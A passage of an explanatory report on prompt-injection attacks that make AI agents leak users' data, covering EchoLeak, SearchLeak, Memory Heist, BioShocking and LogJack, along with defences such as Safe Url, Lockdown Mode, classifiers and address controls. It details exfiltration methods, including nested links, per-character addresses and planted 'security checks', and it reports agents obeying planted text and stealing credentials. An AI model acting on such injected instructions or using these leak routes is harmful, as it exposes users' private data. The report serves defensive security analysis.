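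Microsoft is in the best position to know, because its own services made the final requests in all four attacks. However, it has an interest in reassuring customers, and these short statements don't explain how it searched. An employer would struggle to check this independently, since its network log of a SearchLeak attack would normally contain only Bing's name.

One public record, OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), classifies the attack as "directly causing harm". The record is an entry in an AI incident monitor. It carries a notice that AI generated its description, and it doesn't identify a victim. It appears to treat Varonis's demonstration as an actual theft.

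Outside companies already use links that contain prompts to reach an AI assistant's memory. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind buttons offering an AI summary. The companies wanted to influence later answers, not take data, so they tried to make the assistant remember them as trusted sources or recommend them first.

### Trusted relays and late checks

The last request in each attack came from a Microsoft service. EchoLeak used Teams and SearchLeak used Bing, while Reprompt and CoSnitch used Copilot's ability to fetch pages. The victim never had to connect to the attacker's server.

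Reddy and Gujral advise developers to allow only the first-party hosts that an application needs, without wildcards that admit whole families of hosts. This would shorten the list, but a company's own hosts can also be relays, as with Microsoft's Teams and Bing. Varonis recommends looking for any permitted host that will fetch an address supplied by a user. This is a better test, but it is harder to apply in a large company, where another team can add such a feature to a permitted host at any time. A CSP can also allow only certain paths on a host. If Copilot needed only ordinary pictures from Bing, Microsoft could have allowed the path that serves them without allowing image search.

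Two of the failures were partly due to timing. In SearchLeak, the sanitiser ran after the browser had requested the image, and in Reprompt, the check covered the first request but not its repetition. Varonis concludes from SearchLeak that applications must sanitise an answer as they display it rather than after it is complete. An image tag may arrive in several pieces, so the application has to hold back an unfinished tag until it can check all of it, which causes a short delay. Sanitising during display would not have helped against EchoLeak, where the link filter ran in time but did not recognise the notation the attack used.

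### What Microsoft says it blocks

Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model writes. Its classifier for planted text is probabilistic. Microsoft says that after Rehberger reported a leak through Markdown images, it added a deterministic block on sending data that way. It took similar steps against other methods, including certain untrusted links, and says it looks for variants of each problem reported to it.

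Microsoft published this account in July 2025, two months after it finished repairing EchoLeak. The account doesn't explain how the blocks work or which Copilot products have them, so outsiders can't tell what the guarantee covers. Less than a year later, SearchLeak sent data out through an image in a Copilot answer. The code block that should have prevented this was a fixed rule that didn't depend on the model's judgement, but Microsoft's software applied it too late. A deterministic control can therefore fail if its designers overlook a notation, a relay or the moment when the browser sends a request.

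Microsoft combines display controls with other measures. An organisation can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, which limits what a leak can contain. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. In separate guidance, Microsoft advises developers to design systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed. For an assistant that can open web pages, this means checking the addresses it requests as well as the answer it displays.

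## Controls on the addresses an agent may open

In Reprompt and CoSnitch, Copilot opened the attacker's address itself, so a filter on the displayed answer could not have caught the leak. The software that carries out the agent's requests can still block them, but it usually has little information to base this on except the web address.

A web address can carry data because a site's owner decides what most of the address means. The browser uses the host name to find the server, then sends it the rest of the address, up to any # sign, as text that the server can accept and log. Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, notes that Claude's page-fetching tool makes only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to read a page, which leaves the address as the only place to hide data. A tool with read-only access to the web can therefore still send messages to anyone who runs a server. In October 2025,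 Willison noted a test by Brave in which a user only had to send the Fellou browser to a hostile page. The browser's agent then opened Gmail, read the title of a recent email and put it in the next address it requested.

### Why approving whole domains fails

Developers often restrict an agent to a list of allowed domains. The agent can still leak data through a site on the list if that site stores what visitors send, as Google Forms did in the Superhuman leak, or lets the attacker see a log of incoming requests, as webhook.site did in the attack on Antigravity.

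A permitted site can also redirect an agent to a site that isn't permitted. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a flaw on claude.com, where any address beginning claude.com/redirect/ sent the visitor to the site named in the rest of the address. Google checks ad addresses by host name, so an attacker could place a search ad that displayed a genuine claude.com address but led to another site. An agent whose software checked only the first host name could be redirected in the same way.

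An allowed domain can also get a new owner. Salesforce's content security policy for its Agentforce assistant still allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. According to Willison, security researchers registered the domain and showed that details of sales leads arrived in their server's logs.

A very short list of allowed addresses avoids most of these problems but keeps the agent away from most of the web. OpenAI says that strict lists produce frequent false alarms, so people learn to click through warnings without thinking.

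### Safe Url

OpenAI's own control, Safe Url, approves exact addresses instead of domains. It relies on the idea that an address which already exists publicly, independently of any user's conversation, is unlikely to contain that user's private data. OpenAI described the procedure in January 2026:

1. A crawler, which explores public pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
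2. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, the software looks for exactly that address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads the page or image without asking.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning before anything opens.

Safe Url would have stopped the request to the address that contained Ines's appointment, because the address did not exist until her agent composed it and no crawler would have recorded it. The rule also covers redirects better than a list of domains does, because an address that passes data through a trusted site's redirect page must match a recorded address in full, including the data.

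The warning displays the address with a notice that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation, and the user can copy or open it. The software doesn't need to recognise private data in the address, which helps when an attacker has had the data encoded. But it will stop some harmless requests, such as those for a page published that morning or an unlisted document. Addresses that the user types are an exception. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats them as safe for the rest of the chat.

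In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that the Safe Url mechanism applies to ChatGPT, to navigation and bookmarks in Atlas, and to searches and navigation in Deep Research. Canvas and Apps, two ChatGPT features that let the agent create and use small applications, have a similar control. The applications run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent. OpenAI says that the model refuses to send the data in most of the attacks the company knows of, and that Safe Url is for cases in which an attacker has persuaded the model to send it.

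OpenAI intends Safe Url only to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the addresses it fetches. Safe Url doesn't establish that a page is truthful or free of hostile instructions, and it gives little protection when the agent types data into a page it has already opened. The SOPBench tests, in which Atlas put private data into posts and forms, measured leaks of that kind.

Rehberger reported the image version of this leak to OpenAI in early 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he calls the new control a significant improvement but not a complete solution. His main objection is that an attacker can still spell out data with one address per character, as in ZombieAgent, if the addresses are public. Anyone with a reasonably large website probably already has the necessary 36 pages in the index. OpenAI acknowledges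 this method in its technical paper.

He also doubts that every developer at OpenAI will know about the control and use it. His doubt has some basis, since OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, was missing from the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS. Any feature that fetches addresses, such as a link preview, needs the same check.

### Anthropic's rule for web_fetch

Safe Url depends on whether an address is public, whereas Anthropic's page-fetching tool, web_fetch, lets Claude open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. An address can come from the user's message, from a tool that the developer's own software runs, or from the results of an earlier search or fetch, but Claude can't open one it has composed itself.

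This rule needs no index of the web, and it lets Claude open a new or unlisted page as soon as a user supplies the link. It also blocks the most common attack, in which an attacker plants text instructing the model to add private data to the end of an address. However, an attacker can easily get an address into a conversation. When Anthropic released the tool to developers in September 2025, Willison pointed out that many applications paste outside text into the "user message", where the rule allows Claude to open any links it finds. If an application pasted in an email this way, Claude could open the links in that email.

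ChatGPT had a similar weakness at the time, since the addresses used in the ZombieAgent attack also arrived in an email. Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 26 September 2025 and three days later sent an improved version of the attack, which it says worked every time. OpenAI did not fix the flaw until 16 December. Safe Url would not accept an address just because an email contained it, so an attacker would first have to get the address into the crawler's index.

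Anthropic warned developers that some risk remained and advised against using the tool where Claude handles sensitive data alongside untrusted text. It suggested limiting the domains or the number of fetches, or turning the tool off.

### The Memory Heist

In July 2026 Paul showed that the rule also failed in the ordinary Claude app, without added tools or experimental settings. Claude has access to a lot of information about the user that it could leak. According to Paul, the app condenses the user's recent conversations each day into a few paragraphs about the user and includes these in every new chat. Claude can also search the full chat history.

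Paul first asked Claude to open an address containing Paul's name on a server that Paul controlled. The tool blocked the request because Claude would have had to compose the address. But the tool accepted links from pages it had already fetched, so Paul used nested links, with a server that created each page as Claude reached it. Claude spelled out "ayush-paul" by following ten links.

Claude had done this at Paul's request. Claude had not reliably followed simpler injections, so Paul needed a plausible pretext to make it do the same when a user only wanted to visit a website. Paul disguised the site as a coffee shop's and put it behind a fake security check, with instructions for AI assistants to identify their users by navigating the alphabetical pages. Willison adds that the server showed this check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to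 spot.

In the demonstration, Claude leaked Paul's full name, employer and home town while the conversation looked innocuous. A home town is a common answer to an account-recovery question, so this leak could help someone break into another account. Claude's memory can also contain far more sensitive material, such as health or relationship problems, though leaking a long passage would take many more page visits.

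In the attack, every address came from the site, but Claude chose which links to open, and its choices depended on the user's private data. Anthropic had based its rule on the assumption that only addresses Claude wrote could reveal that data. The software applied the rule correctly, and Anthropic's documentation had listed links from fetched pages as permitted since the tool's release.

Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Les gens leur confient tout », on décortique la faille*, confirms that Anthropic has fixed the flaw. According to Willison, the company paid Paul no bounty, saying its staff had already found the problem. The fix makes Claude less useful for browsing because it can no longer follow links from a fetched page. Claude now has to find each further page through a search or ask the user for its address.

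Developers who build their own agents on Claude do not get the same protection automatically. A later edition of Anthropic's documentation, *Web fetch 工具*, still lists links from fetched pages as permitted by default. Developers can exclude them with the url_sources setting. The tool now also refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or API key, unless the user or developer supplied that key or password. This check would not have stopped Paul's attack, which spelled out a name.

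Anthropic also warns about tools that repeat what Claude gives them. If Claude writes a program that prints an address, the address comes back as a tool result, and web_fetch accepts it by default, so Claude can open an address it wrote itself. A developer can prevent this by excluding the tool that runs the program as a source of addresses.

### How much a choice of address reveals

An agent can leak only a limited amount of data through its choice between fixed addresses. Suppose the agent may open any of N addresses, and the attacker can see which one it opens. One visit can then distinguish at most N possibilities, so it reveals up to log₂(N) bits. A series of k visits can distinguish up to N^k possibilities, so it reveals up to k × log₂(N) bits.

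With 32 pages, each visit gives 5 bits. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits. Three visits give only 15 bits, but four give 20, so four visits are enough for any code.

| Permitted addresses | Bits per visit | Visits needed for any six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 32 | 5 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 |

These are the fewest visits an attacker could need. To use 32 pages efficiently, the model would have to convert the code to another number system, which it might get wrong. Assigning one page to each digit is easier for the model and takes six visits. Rehberger suggests that an attacker could instead use thousands of pages, each with its own meaning. If the answer comes from a short list, such as a list of medical conditions, a single visit could be enough.

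An exact-match list still greatly reduces the leak. Anthropic's tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If an agent could fill 200 of those with any of 64 symbols, one request could contain 1,200 bits. With a list of 32 fixed pages, sending the same amount would take 240 visits. The list therefore protects a long email or document much better than a login code or a surname. Filters that examine one request at a time would help no more against a leak spread over many visits than against the split secrets that Lan and colleagues studied.

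### Limits on repeated visits and on the number of fetches

Rehberger proposes two further restrictions. The software could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it if the agent requests the same address again, or it could refuse a second visit in the same session. Either would interfere with an attack that uses one page per character, since most words and many codes repeat a character.

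The effect depends on whether the attacker knows the order of the visits. If the agent can open each of 32 pages only once, there are 32 × 31 × 30 × 29 = 863,040 possible sequences of four visits. This is slightly fewer than the million possible codes, so the attacker would sometimes need a fifth visit. If requests arrive out of order, the attacker learns only which pages the agent opened. Four visits then give only 35,960 combinations, and the attacker would need at least six visits.

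An attacker with more pages can avoid both problems. As in Radware's attack, each position in the code can have its own set of addresses. For six digits this takes 60 pages, and the agent opens six of them, once each and in any order. Paul's site avoided repetition by including all the letters so far in each address, so the last one contained the whole name. Safe Url would have made this harder, since the crawler would have had to find each of those pages before Claude did. But anyone with a blog could easily get 60 ordinary pages into a public index.

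Developers can also limit the number of fetches, though Anthropic's tool has no limit by default. Suppose a developer allows five and the attacker builds a site like Paul's with 32 links on each page. Claude uses one fetch to open the home page. The links it follows with the other four can reveal one of 32⁴ = 1,048,576 possible values, just enough to cover every six-digit code. The limit applies to a single turn of the conversation, so a longer secret could keep leaking after the user's next message. A lower limit would prevent the attack but would also stop Claude from comparing several pages, which is one of the main reasons to give it the tool.

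### Lockdown Mode

The calculation depends on the attacker seeing which address the agent opens. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode prevents this for web browsing. ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, and no live request leaves the network OpenAI controls, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. If planted text made the agent open page 17 of 32, the attacker's server would receive no request.

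OpenAI announced the mode in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026), it was first available to businesses, universities, healthcare organisations and teachers. By June, OpenAI was extending it to personal accounts, including free ones (Willison, 2026).

This protection limits or removes several useful features. Search results may be old or missing, and ChatGPT may not display images in its ordinary answers. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the mode turns off Deep Research and agent mode completely. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis, though it can work on files that the user uploads. On personal accounts, users can turn the mode off for a single chat, so the protection may be off when a task involves live websites.

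Willison approves of the design because it enforces fixed restrictions instead of relying on a model, which an attacker might also deceive, to judge each request. He infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined attacker. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, describes the mode as a tool for people at elevated risk, for whom the protection justifies losing some functions. Willison's inference is reasonable, since Safe Url alone still lets an agent reveal a few bits with each page it opens.

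Lockdown Mode does not block every way that data can leak. It leaves network access unchanged in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In workspaces managed by an organisation, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them to be especially careful with apps that can write to outside services, unless they are confident that only trusted people will see the result. The attack through Atlassian support tickets used this kind of write access, and the agent did not have to open a web address.

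## Filtering inputs compared with controlling outputs

An address check would not stop the support-ticket attack. An input filter could stop it before the agent wrote anything, but only if it recognised the planted text, which the attacker can keep rewriting.

### How input defences work

The most common input defence is a classifier, a small language model trained on harmless text and known injections. The classifier scores each new page or tool result, and the software treats anything above a chosen threshold as hostile. The software can block the whole text or, as *AgentSys* (2026) explains, remove only the suspicious passage and give the rest to the agent. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

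The classifier has to check everything that enters the context from outside. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) therefore proposes a checkpoint on every tool result, including search results, files and retrieved pages. The check has to be fast, because a delay of several seconds at each step would make the agent unusable. Anthropic runs such checks, which it calls probes, in many of its products.

Marking keeps outside text in the input but shows the model where that text begins and ends. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text. WebMCP lets a site mark a tool's output as untrusted, which is useful when the tool returns customer reviews or comments. But a hostile site can leave the label off, an honest one may forget it, and the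 model may not act on it. Search Engine Journal's *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents Can Be Used To Hijack* quotes Google's guidance that it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself".

Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source, so that those from the developer and the user take priority over anything in a web page. The training examples include instructions planted in the data, and the correct response is to continue the user's task. This needs no separate filter, but the model has to apply what it learned to attacks that were not in the examples.

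### Published success rates

In August 2025, Anthropic piloted its browser agent, Claude for Chrome. Willison noted at the time that attacks had a success rate of 23.6% on 123 test cases when the agent worked autonomously without added safeguards. Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a later version, tested against an adaptive attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. PYMNTS describes the remaining 1% as a meaningful risk.

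Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a newer test with 110 browser scenarios and ten attempts at each. The agents ran in Claude Cowork, and every scenario was designed so that the agent would encounter the planted text.

| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
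| Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% (one attempt) |

Auto mode combines the input probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so the last column measures input and output defences together. The probes always run in Claude Cowork, so the unprotected rates never apply there.

Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them without adapting them to the models in the table. No attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios, but even for attacks of this kind, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.7% of scenarios, at 95% confidence.

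Another safeguard seems to have made Fable 5.1 more vulnerable. When a classifier flags dangerous cyber or biology content, an older model answers instead. The older model handled only about 16% of attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1.

Anthropic also reports a harder test, in which agents wrote code. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and the attacker made 200 attempts at each. Probes reduced the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80% against Fable 5.1 and from 90.93% to 18.21% against Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% against Sonnet 5. Even with probes, at least one attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, since a real attacker doesn't know the exact task and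 risks detection with each attempt.

The closest figures for Google and OpenAI come from a Gray Swan benchmark that covers coding, tool use and control of a graphical interface, but has no separate browser category. It contains 1,804 attacks that people devised in Gray Swan's public competitions. After 15 attempts, the attacks had succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and between 24% and 53% for most other companies' models. The attacks were fixed in advance, and the models did not all run with the same safeguards.

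OpenAI describes an email attack on ChatGPT that worked 50% of the time in testing when the user asked for research on that day's mail. That rate is for one attack and one request. SOPBench, which comes from outside researchers, measured a rate of 58% for Atlas on discussion sites, which is closer to a rate for a browser agent.

Scores also change as attacks improve. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios in its system card and 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the Fable 5.1 card, the same model scored 2.09% on the new browser scenarios without safeguards, and its Gray Swan score rose to 4.8% on an updated version with more scenarios and attacks. Some of the difference may come from the test settings, but a score near zero can depend on which attacks the testers used. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows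 that the system card for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, also covers prompt injection.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent 1% chance of success. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. For a success rate p and n attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

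| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts down to 1%, a developer would need a rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

Attempts aren't independent if some situations are much more vulnerable than others. If every attempt against Fable 5.1 in the browser test had carried the same 2.64% chance of success, ten attempts at each of the 110 scenarios would have produced at least one success in about 26 of them. The actual number was 10, because the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios.

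VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a graphical interface without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. If the attempts without safeguards were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 86% after ten, so some scenarios probably resisted every attempt.

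The chance of success also depends on whether the attempts reach one agent or many. Suppose 1% of agents always obey a certain text and the rest never do. Sending it 100 times to one randomly chosen agent still has only a 1% chance of success, but sending it once to each of 100 randomly chosen agents has a 63% chance of reaching at least one that obeys.

The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. But a company that notices the failures may block the attacker or fix the weakness.

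Repeating an attack does not make it more likely to get past a fixed output rule. The rule blocks every attempt through a route it covers, but does not stop even one attempt through a route it misses, as happened with Microsoft's image rules in EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

### Attackers who study the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against relying on input defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to defeat 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

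Their automated attacks all worked in a loop. The attacker proposed a text, tested it against the defended model, scored the outcome and used the score to write a better version. One method kept the most successful texts and had a language model vary them. Another trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning. A third used gradients, which are calculations from inside the target model that show which changes to the text would help. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

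| Type of defence | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Marking and prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Success rate above 95% |
| Marking and prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor | Above 90% |
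| Classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Made the model do a different task, with over 80% accuracy |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material from the model, so they are less relevant to data leaks. The other ten address prompt injection.

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than standard, fixed ones, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. Repeating the user's request does little against these texts, because the model treats the attacker's action as part of that request. The attacks on StruQ often imitated the developer's instructions, which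 defeated its training to rank those instructions above outside text.

The hidden tests relied on keeping information from the attacker. One of them, MELON, runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text. Attackers who knew this wrote text that told the agent to behave normally if it was only summarising. Even when attackers did not know this, their search found texts that happened to work only in the real run.

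Human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

These results show that a determined attacker can defeat the defences, but they don't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The researchers assumed a large computing budget and, for the classifiers, gave the attacking software the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who leaves a comment on a forum normally gets no such feedback. But if the defence is in a public product, the attacker can set up an account and test texts privately before using one on others.

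Nasr and colleagues found that combining several classifiers did not solve the problem, but they still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the live web were crude, so a crude filter could catch many of them.

### Hostile text that looks like ordinary work

An attacker may not need an elaborate search if the planted text suits its surroundings. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this with agents that investigate faults in cloud systems. These agents read error logs, which often include whatever a user typed before the error, so an outsider can plant text there by causing an error. Shah wrote 32 attacks in the form of log entries, error reports and similar records, most of which presented a harmful command as a routine repair.

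Google's Model Armor detected none of the 32 attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected one, which was labelled as a system override. An open-source classifier from Protect AI also detected one, but it wrongly flagged a harmless record. Amazon's filter does not inspect tool results, so Shah could not score it on this test. Shah reports that the filters detected the same attacks without the log formatting. The surrounding material evidently made the commands look normal.

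Shah wrote the attacks and tested cloud logs, so the detection rates don't carry over directly to browsers. The same problem could still occur there, because a web page also surrounds planted text with legitimate material. When Shah reported Model Armor's failure, Google replied that its reward programme didn't cover bypasses of its AI safety filters.

*LogJack* also shows that recognising an attack is not enough. Shah's software intercepted every command before it could run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the planted instruction in 115 of 160 trials and never issued the planted command word for word, but in 31 trials it issued a different command that the software classed as dangerous. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious address from the planted command and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a production system. In real use, a check on the command itself might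 stop such actions, whether or not anyone had detected the injection.

In its BioShocking test of AI browsers in June 2026, LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that once an agent had accepted that the usual rules did not apply, the game instructed it to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirected the agent to the user's GitHub repository, where it copied login credentials and sent them to the attacker.

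The attack worked on all six products that LayerX tested: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Claude's extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. None of the agents identified the theft as a breach of its rules. The stolen credentials were a harmless test file. LayerX, which sells browser security, showed that the attack can work on each product but didn't measure how often it does. It tested whole products, so the results don't show whether a product had an input classifier or, if it did, whether the classifier failed.

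A filter would have to identify the purpose of the whole sequence, because neither a puzzle with wrong answers nor an instruction to copy text is hostile in itself. OpenAI likewise argues that the "AI firewalls" some companies place between an agent and the web often lack the context to detect a well-developed attack, which it considers as difficult as detecting a lie.

### What each approach has to recognise

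An input filter has to detect a hostile purpose in any language, format or style, whereas an output control has to detect a forbidden destination or action. There are usually fewer of these than ways to write a hostile instruction, and a developer can often list them in advance. A rule that allows only certain addresses doesn't depend on the attacker's text, so changing the wording can't change which addresses are allowed.

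This advantage is smaller for posts and forms, where a fixed rule can't distinguish a transfer the user wanted from one an attacker requested. Developers therefore often use a second model to judge the action, as in Anthropic's tool-call classifier and Chrome's check on the agent's plan. If the second model reads the hostile page, the attacker may deceive it too. If it sees only the user's request and the proposed action, it is better protected but may misjudge an action that makes sense only with the page's content.

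An input filter that reads a page's code can find text that the user cannot see, but it will miss instructions in an image unless it also examines images. An output control doesn't depend on where the instructions were or whether anyone has seen similar wording before. However, it may not stop data from leaving by a new route, such as a permitted server that forwards data or the nested links in the Memory Heist, where every address followed the rules.

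In Lan and colleagues' experiment, with one of the output filters in place, the agent was still misled into trying to send the secret in 83.3% of runs, but the filter blocked every attempt. The standing instruction reduced the number of attempts but blocked none of those that remained.

### False alarms, delay and lost work

When injections are rare, a filter that is right 99% of the time can still produce mostly false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about eight in every million pages they searched. A filter that caught all eight and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million pages, or 1,250 for every real injection. An agent that reads mostly email from strangers might encounter injections more often, so a smaller share of the filter's alarms would be false.

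False alarms can be hard to notice. *Beyond Pattern Matching* points out that if a filter removes a harmless passage, the agent may give a worse answer, and nobody will know why. According to *AgentSys*, filters also wrongly flag ordinary requests from other people, which make up most of the content of many emails. Nasr and colleagues found that the classifiers already had higher false-alarm rates than the other defences they examined, and making them stricter would raise those rates further.

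Some tasks also require the agent to follow instructions it finds. A user may ask it to install software according to a project's guide, or to carry out the requests in a colleague's email. Wang and colleagues found in their survey that most tests omit such tasks. A defence can then score well by making the agent ignore all outside instructions, although this would make the agent useless for many jobs.

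Output controls also have drawbacks. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, including text filters and controls on the agent's actions. Some action controls used up to three times as much computing as an unprotected agent, and others refused so early that the agent could not complete complex tasks. The text filters used less computing but did not reliably stop sophisticated attacks. None of the eight defences provided strong security while keeping the agent useful and delays short.

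When an output control asks the user to confirm an action, the user can at least see a false alarm and allow the action. This works well only if warnings are rare.

### Leaks without an attack and harm without a leak

When an agent leaks data by mistake, there is no injection for a filter to detect. Agents leaked data this way through their clicks in AgentTell and through their form entries in GapLeak.

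An output control could catch some of these leaks, for instance by comparing the fields in a form with the information the user had agreed to share. It would probably miss a revealing click, because the link is an ordinary part of the site and the request contains no private text.

Output controls designed to stop leaks have a weakness too, because planted text can cause harm without sending data anywhere. The text can make an agent give its user a false answer, delete files, buy the wrong product or approve an outsider's access on a site where the user has allowed it to act. A list of permitted addresses would allow all of this. A filter that removes the planted text before the model reads it prevents all these outcomes and can also keep the text out of the agent's long-term memory.

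Output controls can limit an agent's harmful actions. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker whom some callers will try to deceive. The worker may not see through every lie, so the employer's software limits the refunds that the worker can give. A similar limit on an agent's purchases would hold even if the agent had been misled. But designers have to anticipate each type of harm and set a limit for it, and it is hard to see what limit would stop an agent from giving a false answer.

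Using filters as well as output controls makes sense because an attack then has to get past both. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat its probes and its tool-call classifier "independently". If each missed 10% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both. If the same persuasive text tends to get past both, the share could be close to 10%. A fixed limit on destinations is less likely to fail at the same time as a text classifier, because the wording of an attack doesn't affect the limit.

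### Which approach would have broken each attack

The table applies both approaches to attacks and leaks that researchers have published. The EchoLeak attack is known to have passed Microsoft's classifier. The other entries are judgements based on how each attack or leak worked.

| Attack or leak | Input filter | Output-side control |
|---|---|---|
| Comet posts a login code on Reddit | Possibly, because the comment's instructions had nothing to do with a summary | Only a check on posts, since the data stayed on a site the user had opened |
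| Superhuman sends emails to a form | Possibly | Yes, but only with Google Forms excluded from the permitted image addresses |
| EchoLeak | No, the email passed the classifier | Yes, with no relay among the permitted hosts |
| ShadowLeak | Unlikely, because the email resembled normal office work | Yes, a check for exact public addresses |
| ZombieAgent | Possibly, because the email contained an unusual set of addresses | Partly, because the attacker could use addresses that were already public |
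| Memory Heist | Possibly | Yes, a ban on following links from fetched pages |
| Reprompt | Only if it treated the prompt in the link as untrusted | Yes, if it checked repeated requests too |
| SearchLeak | Only if it treated the query in the link as untrusted | Yes, by sanitising the answer as it arrived or excluding the relay |
| CoSnitch | Only if it treated the prompt in the link as untrusted | Yes for the web request, no for the change to memory |
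| HashJack | Yes, by removing the part of the address after the # sign | Depends on what the attacker asks for |
| BioShocking | Unlikely, because the page looked like a game | Yes, if it stopped credentials from one site reaching another |
| Hossen's consent screen | Unlikely, because the note resembled a workflow reminder | Only a check on approvals |
| BragJack | No, the commands came through a trusted channel | Little, because the extension could alter the trusted page and its traffic |
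| Revealing clicks in AgentTell | No, there was no injection | Unlikely, because the links were ordinary |
| Unnecessary form fields in GapLeak | No, unless it recognised the request as excessive | Yes, if it knew which details the user had agreed to share |

Output controls do better than input filters on most of the thefts, but many of the entries depend on a condition that the real product did not meet. For example, Microsoft already restricted image addresses when Aim Labs found EchoLeak, and Superhuman restricted them too. Stopping BioShocking and GapLeak would take more than a list of addresses, because the software would have to track which site a piece of data came from or who was allowed to receive it.

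## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Software can track where data came from and where it may go by labelling data when the agent reads it and checking the labels when the agent acts. This is information-flow control, which researchers devised for ordinary programs in the 1970s. A label depends on where the data came from, so the software doesn't have to recognise hostile wording.

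### Integrity labels and reader labels

An integrity label shows whether an outsider could have influenced a piece of data. A reader label lists who may receive it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how labels combine when a model produces something new from several inputs. If any input is untrusted, so is the result. The result's permitted readers are only those who may read every input. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, the readers of a summary of both are

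{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dan} = {Ben, Carla}.

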